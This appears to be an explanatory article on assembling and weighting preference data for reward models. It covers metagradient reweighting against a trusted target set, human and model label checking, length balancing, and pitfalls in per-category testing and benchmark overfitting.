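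When Li and colleagues used a random sample of 30,000 pairs instead, weighted accuracy on their benchmark fell from 71.87% to 67.24%. The model had scored 57.59% before training, so the random sample produced about two thirds of the improvement. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of balance, because the random sample also contained easier tasks, with an average complexity of 4.43 compared with 5.83. Only a test that kept complexity constant could show whether evening out the sources and intensities helped at all.

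Expanding the balanced set to 40,000 pairs made the results worse. The researchers attribute this to complexity too, since the procedure takes the hardest tasks first and has to add easier ones to make a larger set.

Giving each band of intensity equal space means including as many pairs in which one response gets a single detail wrong as pairs in which one response is completely wrong. He et al. found that moderate gaps between responses worked best for general chat, so even coverage may not suit every task.

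### Learn the weights from a trusted set

Instead of choosing an exponent or a set of bands, a developer can calculate which pairs help a model do well on a small, trusted set of examples. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, do this in a loop:

1. Give every training pair a weight $w_i$ of 1 and train a reward model on the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$.
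2. Measure the reward model's loss on the trusted set, called the target set.
3. Calculate how that loss would have changed if each training pair had had slightly more weight.
4. Raise the weights of pairs that reduce the target loss and lower the others, but never below zero.
5. Train again with the new weights.

The third step uses a *metagradient*, a derivative that runs backwards through the training process. It is easiest to see for a single update. If the parameters $\theta$ change to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\sum_i w_i\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, then the effect of one weight on the target loss $L'$ is

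$$\frac{\partial L'(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\,\eta\,\nabla L'(\theta')\cdot\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

The derivative is negative when the update from pair $i$ also reduces the target loss, so that pair gains weight. A derivative calculated over a single update misses how an early pair changes what the model learns from later ones. Driss and colleagues therefore calculate it over longer stretches, typically 5% to 10% of a training run, and found that much shorter stretches worked significantly worse.

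The main test of specialisation used about 155,600 comparisons from LMArena as training data. The target set had 6,796 pairs on mathematics, science and code, labelled by qualified annotators or by checks of mathematical correctness. On another 6,796 pairs of the same kind, learned weights reduced the loss from 0.663 with ordinary training to 0.557. A reward model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.693, so ordinary training on LMArena had taught the model very little about these subjects. In a separate comparison with the same data and target, learned weights reached a loss of 0.578, while the best of three methods that select pairs instead of weighting them reached 0.619.

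Fixing one imbalance with those selection methods can create another. One of them, TracIn, kept the 10% of pairs it rated most useful for the target. The shorter response was preferred in 81% of those pairs, compared with 40% in the full dataset. The reward model trained on them had a loss of 1.739, far worse than guessing. The researchers think the model may have learned to favour short answers, but they didn't test this directly.

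Learned weights also helped with unreliable labels. The researchers mixed 10,000 comparisons that LMArena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users into the human data, and the weights of those pairs fell during training. In another test, they combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with human voters 68% of the time. The combined data did no better than the human labels alone when all pairs were weighted equally, but it did best with learned weights.

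The calculation takes a lot of compute because it repeats the training run several times. On 77,000 pairs with a half-billion-parameter model, it took about 58 GPU-hours to reach a result that no method using less compute matched. To reuse the work, the researchers also trained a simple rule that computes a pair's weight from embeddings of the prompt and both responses. The rule has 4,609 parameters, however large the dataset is. They learned it on about 50,000 pairs with the small model, then applied it to a dataset about three times as large and to reward models with 1.5, three and seven billion parameters. It did better than equal weights at every model size.

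A developer with a few thousand trusted pairs could also just train on them. In one comparison, the best use of a fixed number of trusted pairs was to reserve 250 for learning the weights and add the rest to the training data. This worked better than using all of them for either purpose alone.

### The target set carries the value judgment

Learned weights replace many decisions about sources and categories with one decision about the target set. If that set covers mathematics and science, a pair about comforting a grieving friend gets more or less weight depending on whether it helps or hurts performance on those subjects. The loss on the target set doesn't measure how much worse the reward model has become in other areas.

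What gets rewarded also depends on the target. Driss and colleagues used expert-checked answers as the target in one experiment and LMArena votes on sophisticated prompts in another. In a third, they aimed to rank language models in the same order as LMArena's voters, and the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.541 to 0.625. If those voters punish refusals, a target built from their votes will tend to raise the weight of other pairs in which a refusal lost, even if the developer disagrees with the voters.

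Examining 250 target pairs is still easier than examining 155,000 training pairs. Several people could read all of them, argue about the labels and notice if none concern medical advice. But a target set can be so small that the adjustments fit it too closely. In an experiment with all the LMArena data and a 3,000-pair target, the first few adjustments improved results on new pairs, but later ones overfitted the target set and made the results worse.

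### Clean the labels or collect more pairs?

Reweighting can only use the pairs that a dataset already contains. A developer with more money can collect more pairs or pay people to check the existing ones. Liu and colleagues compared their filtered dataset with the 378,000 pairs it came from and with an older mix of about 700,000 pairs from eight sources. The scores are averages on RewardBench:

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
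|---|---|---|
| Older mix, 700,000 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| New sources, 378,000 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| New sources after filtering, 80,000 | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to different sources, although the team presents it as evidence that quality matters more than quantity. The switch raised the scores by 4.9 and 4.5 points, while filtering added only 0.7 and 1.2. Filtering did show that about four fifths of the pairs were unnecessary for this benchmark.

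For their second version, Liu and colleagues combined careful checking with far more data, gathering 40 million public pairs and keeping 26 million. They first spent eight rounds on about a million pairs. In each round, annotators checked some of the pairs, and the team used the current reward model's mistakes on those pairs to find similar unchecked ones. Language models then labelled the new pairs, with human-checked examples in the prompt. Reward models and language models did all the checking for the remaining millions.

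To find out which part of the process mattered, the researchers added pairs from the first round to a starting dataset and checked them in different ways. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models did the checking without human examples, and by 2.3 points when people did it. Adding human-checked examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with language models alone, and cost much less than having people check everything.

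The information and tools given to annotators also made a difference. In a separate test, the same annotators checked three different sets of pairs, with a different amount of help for each. Their checking raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 1.1 points when they also had the labels for task, controversy and desired qualities. When they had search engines, other language models and detailed rules as well, the gain was 3.2 points. The sets' scores differed by up to 0.6 points before checking, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real.

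Training on another 12 million unchecked pairs produced a model no better than the starting one, while adding more checked data kept improving the scores. The finished eight-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model.

Checking for consistency can exclude unusual preferences. Annotators had to follow guidelines written for each prompt, and the automatic stage kept a pair without further review if its label already matched the reward model's prediction. A preference for blunt feedback on a poem may therefore be mistaken for a labelling error and lost from the data. The team acknowledges that its method may not fully capture minority preferences.

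*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) combined human and model labels for Chinese preference data. Annotators compared responses to 3,260 prompts, and GPT-4o compared every pair of responses to a larger set of 27,861. GPT-4o's choices sometimes formed cycles, so a reward model trained on the human labels filtered out conflicting choices until the rest gave a consistent order. Human labels make up about a tenth of the dataset's 370,000 comparisons, and they also influence which of GPT-4o's comparisons remain.

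The team balanced length separately. They split the pairs by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter, then removed some from the larger group. Longer and shorter responses then win equally often, but the differences in length don't necessarily even out. In the published statistics, preferred responses are still about 16% longer on average than rejected ones in the part GPT-4o labelled, compared with 2% in the human part.

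The finished reward model ordered 83% of pairs correctly on real users' requests in a new Chinese benchmark, compared with 75% for the best earlier model. Some of that advantage probably comes from labelling the benchmark and the human training data by the same procedure. The result is still useful evidence that a small set of human judgments can guide a much larger set of automatic ones, provided the human set covers the tasks that matter. If it contains no poetry, the filter has to rely on human preferences from other tasks when it screens GPT-4o's poetry labels.

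### Test each slice separately

A developer should set aside test pairs from every category before any sampling or filtering, and remove near-duplicates of their prompts from the training data. Besides covering each subject, the test pairs should include exceptions, such as pairs in which a refusal or a one-sentence answer is better. The developer also needs to test the tuned policy on the same categories, because a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy.

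Small slices give imprecise results. If a reward model is right on 70% of 200 fiction pairs, the margin of error is about six points. With 1,000 pairs, it is about three. Testing both versions of a model on the same pairs makes a difference between them easier to detect, but 20 pairs still can't show much.

Someone then has to decide which losses are acceptable. Suppose a new mix raises accuracy on code by four points and lowers it on fiction by three. The simple average rises by half a point, but if users ask for fiction three times as often as code, the average weighted by use falls by 1.25 points. UltraMix's developers used a benchmark average that would not have counted a loss on fiction.

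Repeated testing can also produce a mix that suits the benchmark better than it suits users. If a developer trains models on 20 equally good mixes and tests each model on 500 questions, with each right about 80% of the time, the best score will be about three points above average by chance if the errors are independent. The gap is probably smaller in practice because the models are tested on the same questions, but it is still large compared with many gains researchers report.

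A reward model can score higher on RewardBench without being better in general. In results that Liu and colleagues collected, QRM-Gemma, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, scored 94.4 on RewardBench, and RM-Mistral, an older seven-billion-parameter model, scored 80.9. But on the other six benchmarks, RM-Mistral averaged 62.2 and QRM-Gemma 60.1. Of the 20 highest-scoring open models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so much of the apparent progress came from variations on one approach.

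Overlap between training and test prompts can also inflate scores, but it doesn't always. About 5,000 prompts in the original Skywork-Reward dataset may have overlapped with RewardBench. After Liu and colleagues removed those pairs and retrained their models, the average RewardBench scores rose by about half a point. But the retrained eight-billion-parameter model averaged 69.1 on the seven benchmarks in the later paper, compared with 70.1 for the original, so a developer who looked only at RewardBench would have chosen the weaker model.

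The team had already faced this uncertainty when a further round of filtering raised the larger model's RewardBench score to 96.8. They held that version back because they couldn't tell whether it gave a better training signal or was only better at the benchmark, and they wanted to test it first by using it to tune a policy.
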